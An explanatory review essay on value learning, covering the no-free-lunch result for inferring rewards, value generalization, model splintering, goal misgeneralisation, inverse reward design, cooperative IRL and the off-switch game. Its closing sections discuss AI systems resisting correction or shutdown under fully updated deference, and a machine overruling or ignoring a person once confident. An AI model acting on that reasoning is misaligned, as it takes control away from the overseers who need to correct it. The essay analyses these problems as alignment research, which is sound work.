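| Learn the planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version without either assumption predicted behaviour in new worlds best, but its inferred reward was almost worthless. It earned the same 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the network explained the behaviour almost entirely through the planner and that the inferred reward hardly depended on the demonstrator. Christiano described this situation, and testing predictions in a new environment would not have revealed it.

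With either assumption, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network was a crude planner. When the researchers replaced it with exact planning formulas for an optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward earned 98.1% for demonstrators who were optimal, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. The reward inferred with the exact formulas also earned at least 96% for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, but only 8.7% for a noisy but otherwise rational demonstrator.

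The biases did little damage in these worlds, but noise did a lot. Shah explained to Filan that a machine could do well mostly by finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased demonstrator often ends up there anyway. Biases could matter much more in tasks where people regularly fail to reach their goals.

Both extra assumptions have weaknesses. People may be far from optimal in the tasks where they most need help, and known rewards are easier to find in games and experiments than in ordinary life. Rawat and Rust mention studying a player's serves by assuming that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, which helps researchers infer what the player believes about the chances. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does. Both versions also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah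 and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned from lottery tickets might not apply to choosing a career.

In the interview, Shah said he would not bet on this method mattering for the alignment of very capable AI. He preferred a system that uses many kinds of evidence. If its user wanted it to design a city, for example, it would read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the user.

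### Asking people about their mistakes

A more direct approach is to ask the person. If asked why she kept pressing left after the roads had swapped, the driver would have said that she forgot. Christiano's table includes such answers, but the no-free-lunch result still applies to them, because speaking is also behaviour. The learner has to assume that what she says about her mistakes is true.

Armstrong illustrates what that assumption can establish with an example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. He says he is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If we trust his expressions of regret, he wants the sword. But he could still be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails to lie. If he also goes out of his way to get swords, it becomes simpler to suppose that he is rational, and a preference for simplicity can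 finally help us choose between the two explanations.

Stated regret isn't always reliable, however. A person may praise a present because a beloved relative is watching. The learner then needs a rule for when to believe people, and Armstrong points out that a complicated rule about context brings back much of the original difficulty. He suggests asking people which of their expressions of regret were genuine, and using their answers to refine the rule. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, he also treats strong emotions and the stories people tell about themselves as evidence, but expects different people and cultures to resolve conflicts between these kinds of evidence very differently.

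Seeing how a person reasons may help to identify what they want when their words don't. In the draft's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she may want either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She has a strong hand, but Bob seems very confident. If she wants money, she calls his bet because her cards will probably beat his. If she wants him to win, she also calls, because his confidence suggests that he has better cards. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell the two motives apart. They would first have to know what each part of it referred to, which is much harder in a brain than in a short program with labelled variables.

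Even an agent's complete and fully labelled program may not be enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another. The agent might want to press the first button until the switch overrides its will. It might want to press the second but be unable to until the switch sets it free. Or the switch might change what it wants. All three descriptions fit, even though we know everything about how the agent works.

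### Shared psychology and language models

People often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. The no-free-lunch result applies to people too, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observing behaviour. Almost everyone would say that the driver who pressed left had forgotten about the roads, not that she hated being Home. A machine with the same assumptions would rule out the reversed reward at once.

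In 2018 the main obstacle was writing these assumptions down. Mindermann and Armstrong compare judging irrationality to social skills, which feel simple to us but are very hard to express as an algorithm. Language models have made this much easier, because human text is full of people explaining what they meant to do and why they failed. A developer can ask a model whether the driver probably forgot, without first defining forgetting. The post with the Kasparov example argues that large language models can provide normative assumptions. GIFT, the method for matching new objects to old ones, relied on a similar ability.

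The no-free-lunch result still applies. A language model learns to predict what people write, including what they write about mistakes, and the developer has to assume that those judgements are a good guide to what people want. This normative assumption is far more reasonable than assuming that everyone is optimal apart from random noise. Using a language model also transfers better than using a fixed list of biases, because the model can consider mistakes that no list includes. Its judgements need checking against those of real people, because the results of Molinaro and colleagues suggest that a model that describes human motives well may not share them.

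People also differ in how they explain and judge behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A language model could reproduce either view, depending on its training and the wording of the question. If a machine used the model's answers to decide which of someone's choices to overrule, rewording the question could change which choices it overruled.

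*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether people always have a definite preference for a machine to infer. It disputes that human behaviour roughly maximises a reward, and argues that people have values they can't measure on a single scale and construct some of their preferences as they go. Someone choosing between a career and caring for a parent may not have settled how to weigh the two until she decides. A learner that inferred a fixed weighting from her hesitation, and treated the rest of her behaviour as error, would attribute to her a preference she never had.

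## Outcomes the person never had a chance to choose

A learner could understand every mistake the commuter makes and still not know whether she would like the new ferry, because she has never had the chance to take it or refuse it. The theorems about transfer don't cover the ferry either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls predicting such preferences the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would hate to have a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it by running away from one.

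A person's behaviour can reveal how she values only some of the outcomes she cares about. A learner's estimate may match her values for all of those outcomes and still be wrong about the rest.

A system can sometimes infer these missing preferences from other people's choices. Spotify can recommend a band that a listener has never heard, because people with similar tastes have listened to it. But many preferences depend on circumstances that few others share, and nobody has made a relevant choice about a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe.

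These gaps matter more as a system becomes more capable. Software that picks the next song only has to be right about songs, but a system that could redesign a city or alter the climate would have to be right about a huge range of outcomes, with the least data about the strangest ones. As with the quarry track, a planner that searches through all these outcomes will tend to find the ones the learner has overrated.

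### Inferring one value from another

People make this kind of prediction easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion is a threat to that. If people value many things as means to other things, a learner that knows some of their values can work out others. De Font-Reaulx proposes this formula for the value of an outcome o:

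V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and each xᵢ is something else the person cares about that o might affect. The impact on x is the difference in expected value between o happening and o not happening:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. De Font-Reaulx's example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that catching flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she puts her risk at 0.1 with the vaccine and 0.4 without it:

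Impact = [−10 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9] − [−10 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6] = −1 − (−4) = 3

If she neither likes nor dislikes the injection itself, the vaccine is worth 3 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

The learner can now evaluate things that Miriam has never come across. A new nasal spray that cuts her risk from 0.4 to 0.2 would be worth 2 points, and a new strain that doubles her risk to 0.8 would be worth −4. The learner can also work out how bad flu is for Miriam from what she would accept to avoid it. If she would put up with at most 3 points of inconvenience to get the vaccine, and thinks it lowers her risk by 0.3, then flu must be 3/0.3 = 10 points worse than staying well.

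An economist's utility function records how much she values the vaccine but not why. A learner that had stored only the number 3 would still book the appointment even if the vaccine turned out to be useless against this year's strain. A similar confusion of reward with value is a problem in learning from comparisons.

The probabilities also have to describe causes, not just correlations. Flu might be common among vaccinated people because frail people are more likely to get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx therefore uses the probability of flu if someone were to bring about the vaccination, a notion from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

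De Font-Reaulx thinks this is good for long-term safety. A learner that knows people want to eat, breathe and see their children grow up can infer that they would hate a catastrophe nobody has lived through. That seems right, because a catastrophe would damage almost everything people care about, so it hardly matters if the learner misjudges how much they care about each thing. It is much less clear that the learner can make the right inference about outcomes that serve some values and damage others. A drug that abolished grief would spare people great pain, but it might also weaken their attachment to those they had lost. Whether they would want it depends on how much they value each, which they may never have had to reveal.

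### What means and ends leave out

The learner still has to find out what people want for its own sake. Perhaps Miriam's employer insists on the vaccine and she doesn't mind flu at all. If b is how bad flu is for her and k is what she gains by satisfying her employer, her behaviour shows only that

k + 0.3b = 3

The nasal spray is worth 2 to her if b = 10 and k = 0, but nothing if b = 0 and k = 3. Watching what she does after she changes jobs would help tell these cases apart, but only because flu and employers are both familiar. De Font-Reaulx offers no experiments showing how often a real learner could separate such motives.

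False beliefs cause a different problem, because the errors they produce carry over into new settings. Suppose Miriam thinks the vaccine gives people flu, and puts her risk at 0.5 if she is vaccinated. Given her beliefs, the vaccine is worth −5 − (−4) = −1, so she refuses it. A learner that assumes she knows the real risks, and can't attribute her refusal to a dislike of the injection itself, will conclude that flu doesn't bother her. It will then undervalue the nasal spray and treat the new strain as harmless.

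If the learner does know what Miriam believes, it can correctly infer her dislike of flu. It then has to choose between respecting her refusal and giving her what she would want if she knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx raises the same question about a man who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves it open. The choice hardly arises for outcomes nobody has imagined, because Miriam has no beliefs about their effects. The learner has to use its own probabilities in the formula, so the result is an estimate of what a better-informed Miriam would want.

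New outcomes may also matter in themselves, and the formula gives no way to calculate r(o). Many people would want the scorpion gone even if they knew it was harmless. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. A new technology might bring experiences that people would love or hate for no further reason. Setting r(o) to zero for such experiences would be a guess, and a bad one if the technology exists to provide them.

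### When familiar features come apart

Even a familiar end can be hard to recognise in a new setting. Take the estimate that the quiet of the back road is worth eight minutes to the commuter. On that road, "quiet" means both low noise and few people. If w₁ and w₂ are the values of these two features in minutes, her trips show only that w₁ + w₂ = 8.

The ferry takes 28 minutes, and its cabin is silent but crowded. It is worth −28 + w₁, compared with −30 + 8 = −22 for the back road. The ferry is therefore better only if w₁ is above 6, and we could not tell whether it is from any number of recorded drives. The boat also rolls, and the old reward has no feature for that, so a planner using it would give seasickness no penalty.

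Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he tells Filan that it happens when the features we used to define a goal stop working because the world, or our understanding of it, has changed. Sometimes an old concept has one obvious successor. A car in a new colour is still a car, and physicists still speak of energy after relativity, though they mean something slightly different by it. Other concepts have several successors. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

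More exactly, the old reward splinters if at least two simple rewards, written in the new features, match it in every old situation but differ in new ones. "Eight minutes for low noise" and "eight minutes for having nobody around" are an example. Without the simplicity requirement, any concept would splinter at once, because rewards like "eight minutes for quiet, except on ferries" also fit every trip the commuter has made.

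A learner can see from the new setting which features no longer occur together, even if nobody says what is good there. Armstrong's example is a set of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another. In training, a zero is always above a zero and a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could equally use the upper left curve of the top digit, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If it then meets images with a zero above a one, it has reason to consider the two digits separately. If the new images had mixed up the left and right halves of the digits instead, it would have needed a different distinction. The new images don't show which digit people meant. Similarly, a learner that saw the crowded cabin would know to ask the commuter about noise and company, but wouldn't know what she would answer.

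Armstrong suspects that the intended meaning is usually easy to find among the candidate interpretations. Suppose an AI system learns from videos of happy people. "Produce videos like these" fits that data perfectly, and a system that acted on it might fill the universe with videos. "Make actual people happy" explains the videos less directly, but far better than an unrelated interpretation, such as one involving the moons of Jupiter. If the system could rule out the first interpretation, the second might be the next best candidate. Armstrong told AXRP that he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

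Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposes a research programme to give AI systems this ability. It has three parts:

1. Recognise that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to people's values. A fresh coat of paint on the ferry doesn't matter, but a crowd might.
2. Work out which features the decision should depend on.
3. Reach a decision, then criticise and improve it by going through the process again, with outside feedback.

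The second step can determine the outcome before any weighing begins. A language model might reasonably recommend "28 minutes in a silent cabin" to the commuter and advise her against "28 minutes in a crowd on a rolling boat".

Armstrong argues that values are harder to extend than ordinary knowledge. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force once it stopped being useful. A system told to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because its new model of the brain works without it. It has to find a successor concept, and no experiment will show that it has picked the right one. He also expects any method that solved this problem to make AI systems more capable in general, so he describes the research as dangerous as well as necessary.

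### A test in a video game

The clearest test so far is older than this programme and much simpler. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. An agent trained in the usual way would run past it and jump up and down against the right-hand wall.

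The researchers' own method, ACE, first collected images from 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward there. It compared these with the training images to produce two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a typical picture for each candidate and chose the coin, and the agent then trained on that reward in the new levels. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

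| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Usual training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The agent with the usual training collected most of its coins because they were on its way. It gained 3.6 percentage points over moving right at random, while ACE with a single human choice gained 16.2, a large improvement for one question. According to the paper's summary, the agent used no new reward information in the new environment, but this is strictly true only of the version that averaged the candidates, which gained 9.9 points.

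It is hard to know how far the result would extend, because ACE is proprietary and the experiment used only one game. Armstrong and colleagues also give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so some of the remaining failures may come from a lack of skill rather than the wrong goal. The task was also fairly easy, since only the coins' positions were new and the person who chose between the pictures already knew that the game was about coins. Someone deciding about a drug that abolishes grief might study both pictures and still not know which to choose.

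### Preferences that form in the new setting

De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. There may be no single way the commuter would judge the ferry. She may come to love it if her first crossing is calm and she meets a friend on board, but she may never take it again if that crossing is rough. Both judgements would be sincere, and there may be nothing about her today that favours one over the other.

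Unlimited data would not remove this difficulty. If we could place her in any simulated situation, with false memories of the life that led up to it, we could watch what she did. But people with different lives have different values, so we would be collecting the preferences of many people she might have become. Even a smaller difference, such as the order in which she heard two moral arguments, might affect her convictions.

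*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* attributes this to people constructing their preferences as they go. A learner that knows only people's past preferences, and not the reasons and values behind them, is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways they would endorse. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can in that context, and then decides. A learner might predict exactly how the commuter would rate the ferry for noise, company and cost, yet have nothing to predict at the second stage because she hasn't weighed them against each other yet. De Font-Reaulx also wants learners to represent the reasons behind preferences, but the formula for V(o) puts every reason on one scale from the start.

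If people weigh their values differently in different contexts, a developer could learn a separate reward for each context. According to the paper, this may be adequate for systems with limited reach. But a system that adds up reward across contexts can gain by steering its user towards contexts where reward is easy to earn, for example by persuading her to ask for simpler things.

Another option is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. This works well for people who are wrong about the facts, like the smoker. But preferences can also change without anyone becoming better informed, as when people take up an art and come to care about it, or lower their hopes to fit what is available. Suppose the commuter now rates the ferry three points below the back road, but would rate it five points above after a month of riding it.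 A planner that serves her present preferences will keep her on the road, while one that serves her future preferences will put her on the ferry. Serving future preferences also gives a planner a reason to look for changes that would make her easy to please. Combining the preferences of all her present and future selves would require a weight for each self, and according to the paper there is no obvious way to choose the weights.

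One reply is to let the person as she is now guide the process. The system would first learn how she wants her views to develop, perhaps with time to think, people to talk to and protection from manipulation. It would then consult only the future selves she could become in that way. This avoids averaging over every life she might have led, and the system has to infer much less at the first step. But it adds another normative assumption, that she is right about how she should change. She might also reach quite different views by two routes she finds equally acceptable.

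Armstrong accepts that there is no hidden true version of human values to find. People have fragments of preferences about the situations they know or can imagine, and the fragments often conflict. He told AXRP that no theory guarantees that we can extend our values to new settings, and none shows that we must fail. His favourite success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the phrase originally meant. The example shows that people can extend a value without a formula. It is weaker evidence that they extended it correctly, because the people who now call it a success hold the extended value, and if history had gone differently, people might have been just as satisfied with the values they ended up with.

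*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts inferred rewards as the target for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they trade time against comfort. For a general-purpose assistant, it proposes replacing preferences with the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume that preferences carry over from one context to another. It would leave hard choices to the person and let her values change without manipulating them. In the commuter's case, it would tell her that the ferry is silent and crowded and tends to roll, and perhaps suggest a trial crossing.

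That is sensible advice about ferries, and it works without knowing in advance what she will think of them. But the paper leaves society to settle standards such as what counts as manipulation. A trial like the ferry crossing also isn't always possible. Some choices about new technologies can't be undone, and some will mainly affect people who have not been born, so the assistant can't hand the decision back to them.

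## Acting on an objective that is only partly known

A machine will sometimes have to act before anyone can say what people would want. Acting on a reward that has transferred badly can have worse results than a failed imitation. When the bridge closed, the clone kept driving into the barrier, which wasted the commuter's morning but didn't take her anywhere she would hate to be. A planner with the wrong reward can still read the map and avoid other cars, so it drives her to the wrong place.

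*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) draws the same contrast for trained agents. An agent that loses its abilities in a new setting can cause accidents, but one that keeps them and pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. A clone can also do serious harm, for example by misjudging a bend, but this becomes less likely as it grows more competent, whereas a planner with the wrong reward becomes more dangerous.

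### Goals that agents acquire in training

Langosco and colleagues trained agents by ordinary reinforcement learning with a correct reward, then changed the environment. One of their games was CoinRun, which Armstrong and colleagues later used to test ACE. In another, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the test levels reversed that ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

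They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent earns little reward in the new environment, yet its behaviour there looks goal-directed. To make "goal-directed" precise, they ask whether agents pursuing various rewards would be more likely to produce the observed trajectory τ than arbitrary policies would. If so, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each reward R that the agent might be pursuing:

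P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) P(R)

This is IRL with the trained agent as the demonstrator.

Such a goal is an interpretation of what a network does, while a reward that IRL infers from a person is an explicit function. Developers can therefore test the inferred reward on new states before anything acts on it, and can keep several versions. The ambiguity also arises differently, because an IRL algorithm never receives the true reward, whereas these agents received it throughout training and still learned to pursue something that merely coincided with it. Both problems can affect one system, because training a policy on an inferred reward may give it a goal that matches neither that reward nor the person's true reward.

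More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if the wrong goal fails in a small enough share of training levels, an agent can pursue it everywhere and still count as nearly optimal. Their remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In a version of the cheese maze, ordinary training worked only when the cheese was away from its usual corner in at least about 10% of levels, while the adversarial methods all succeeded with 1%. In the game with keys and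 chests, however, one adversarial method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was inaccurate.

The remedy also assumes that a reliable reward is available in the levels the adversary picks. Value learning has no such reward, because nobody has told the machine how good the ferry is.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether developers could predict what an agent will pursue. They trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, using more than 100 different training histories, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 kinds of test maze. For about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object was enough to predict which one an agent would reach more often. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences about choices they had not faced in training.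 Goals learned early in training also persisted after a later stage rewarded something else. Shape mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas an agent in one of the 2021 experiments had usually chosen a yellow gem over a red line after training on yellow lines, so it is unsafe to assume that networks always generalise by one kind of feature.

Similar questions arise with language models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model may learn to predict what a human engineer would say instead of what is true, even if every training label is correct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave much more widely.

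### Treating a reward as evidence

An explicit reward has the advantage that a machine can doubt it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward that somebody has written as evidence of what that person wants, and interpret it in the light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour there:

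P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment)

Here β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose Alice programs a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass. She writes −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, and doesn't mention lava because she never thought of it. In her training world, the robot can cross either six squares of dirt or four of grass. We consider four candidates for what she really wants, all equally likely at first:

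| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Value of dirt path | Value of grass path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −10 | −6 | −12 |
| B | −1 | −3 | −1 | −6 | −12 |
| C | −1 | −3 | +8 | −6 | −12 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −1 | −18 | −4 |

For simplicity, suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot over dirt and another that sends it over grass. With β = 1, she would write the dirt reward more than 99% of the time under A, B or C, but less than once in a million under D, so the robot can dismiss D. It can't tell A, B and C apart, because they lead to the same behaviour in a world without lava, so it gives each a probability of one third.

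The same treatment suits a reward inferred by IRL. In one version of the method, the robot works out how it would have behaved in the training world under the written reward, then runs maximum entropy IRL on that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it. The robot thus treats the written reward only as a statement about what is good in that world.

### Averages, worst cases and losses

Alice's robot now reaches a new map. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt.

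| Route | A: lava −10 | B: lava −1 | C: lava +8 | Average | Worst value | Largest loss against the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −13 | −4 | +5 | −4 | −13 | 5 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 13 |

If the robot maximises the average, it drives through the lava. The average value of lava is −1, so the robot acts as though it were sure that lava was as harmless as dirt. For any set of candidate rewards, the plan with the highest average return across the candidates is also the plan with the highest return under their average, so the robot's uncertainty makes no difference to its plan.

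Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst candidate. For a path ξ with features φ(ξ), and candidate weights w, the robot picks the path that achieves

max over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ)

This sends the robot on the detour. In tests on simulated maps with about 5% lava, the robot avoided lava far more reliably with this method than when it followed the written reward. The method still worked well when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers. Every method performed poorly when the robot ran those numbers through a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and target, which could therefore mistake lava for the target.

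Lazzati and Metelli compare losses instead. Let F be the set of rewards that fit the data, J*(r) the best return available in the new environment under reward r, and J(π, r) the return of a policy π. Their rule picks the policy that achieves

min over π of max over r in F of [ J*(r) − J(π, r) ]

As long as the true reward is in F, the true loss can't exceed this value. In the lava example, the rule selects the direct route, which can lose at most 5, while the detour would lose 13 if lava turned out to be valuable. If lava were instead worth −100 under candidate A, the direct route could lose 95, and all three rules would select the detour. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the possible harm and the possible benefit are similar in size.

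Planning for the worst value has a weakness that the loss rule avoids. Adding 20 to the value of every route under candidate A would not change Alice's preferences if A were true, but A would no longer be the worst case for the direct route, so the robot would take that route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have to fix a reference point for each candidate, and in their tests the average features from the training world worked best. The loss rule compares each route with the best one under the same candidate, so the added 20 cancels.

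Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower task of estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest answers among all rewards that fit the person's feedback and returns the midpoint. In an illustration with six pieces of feedback from a simulated person, the answers ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, could have been wrong by at most 0.82, and the answer from an arbitrary fitting reward by as much as 1.64. The true figure was 0.39. Since the range includes zero, no rule for choosing an answer could have determined from this feedback which policy the person preferred.

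Both kinds of caution need limits on how good or bad an unfamiliar outcome could be. Without these limits, planning for the worst value rules out everything new, and the loss rule cannot rank the options because each might lose an unlimited amount. Even with limits, a robot that plans for the worst will avoid good things it has never seen, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Caution did little harm on Alice's map because a familiar detour existed, but a machine that has to treat a new disease has no familiar alternative.

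### Letting a person teach and correct the machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to using uncertainty about the objective well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already described the interaction as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is, so both gain when she teaches and the robot learns.

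In their example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so on her own she would make two staples. A robot that took this as an ordinary demonstration would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An IRL algorithm that assumes people act as if nobody were watching is wrong about anyone who knows that a robot is learning from them.

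This can leave her unable to correct the robot, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show with building blocks. Suppose two blocks already stand in a stack. Shape X needs the next block at the side, while shape Y needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. She wants X, to which the robot gives probability b, and she puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted Y would do this half the time, so an IRL robot's new probability for X is

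b / [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.3, this is only 0.46, and the robot finishes shape Y. She had no better move, because a block on top would have pointed to Y even more strongly. A robot that expects to be taught infers X from a block at the side, because someone who wanted Y would have built upwards to make that clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step. Earlier critics had warned that such robots depend more on assumptions about how people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that these robots still respond more to what a person does, which gives her more control over the result.

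These games are usually too hard to solve exactly, but approximate solutions have improved. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures its partner had in mind. A simulated partner working alone completed 70.8% of the house with about 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, together they completed 79.8%, and the partner needed 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

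### Why deference fades

A machine that asks and accepts correction would be much safer to deploy with a half-known objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot has a reason to behave this way. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. If the action is worth U to her and she allows it with probability π(U), then waiting for her decision gains the robot

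Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

If she always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to book the commuter a ferry ticket. The ferry would leave her either six minutes better off than the back road or ten minutes worse off. The table shows the expected gain in minutes from booking without asking her and from asking first. The last column assumes she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

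| Chance that the ferry suits her | Book without asking | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.20 | 4.20 | 3.48 |
| 90% | 4.40 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| 99% | 5.84 | 5.94 | 5.34 |

At 70%, asking her is worth a great deal even if she sometimes errs, but at 99% the planner does better by ignoring her. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain would defer so often that it would be of little use.

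Critics call this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, asking them can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, so it maximises the average reward like a machine with a fixed goal. It may resist correction even earlier, because if it expects to learn what people want by watching them, it can conclude that staying on to watch is better than letting them switch it off.

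One reply to this objection is that a machine that has learned correctly no longer needs correcting. If the true reward was among its candidates and its model of people was accurate, overruling a mistaken person serves that person's interests. The reply is fair as a point of logic but not very reassuring, because people most need the off switch when the candidates or the model are wrong. A machine with a wrong model may interpret an attempt to stop it as another human error.

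Another reply is that the machine may take a long time to become fully certain, and its deference until then gives researchers time to improve the candidates and the model. Uncertainty is then a temporary safeguard, and how long it lasts depends on how fast the machine learns.

Another answer is Christiano's narrow value learning, in which a machine could also learn that people want to stay in control of it. If deciding for herself is worth one minute to the commuter, then asking her when the machine is 99% sure about the ferry is worth 6.34 minutes, which is more than booking is worth. The machine then has a reason to ask even when it is certain about the ferry. But it would have learned this preference in familiar settings too, and would have to give it enough weight when far more than a ferry ticket was at stake.

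### When the true reward is not among the candidates

All these methods depend on which reward functions are included as candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design would fail in their lava world if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values. If reward were a weighted sum of those values, terrain whose colour was halfway between those of dirt and the target would have to have a reward halfway between theirs. Every candidate would be wrong if that terrain was deadly, so planning for the worst candidate wouldn't help.

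A wrong behavioural model can also exclude the true reward from the candidates, in which case Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee no longer applies. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the options a person had were sometimes catastrophic. Laidlaw and colleagues tested on new houses in Minecraft, so they could draw the candidates from a collection of other houses.

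A machine might at least detect that its candidate objectives no longer suit the setting. One sign is disagreement among them, which is how Alice's robot was alerted to the lava. The machine can't detect the problem this way if every candidate leaves out the same thing, such as seasickness on the ferry.

Another sign is behaviour that is very unlikely under every goal the robot is considering. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot which sees such behaviour would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This catches some errors, but a wrong reward can predict behaviour very well, as it did for the person who worked at a boring task for 99 days.

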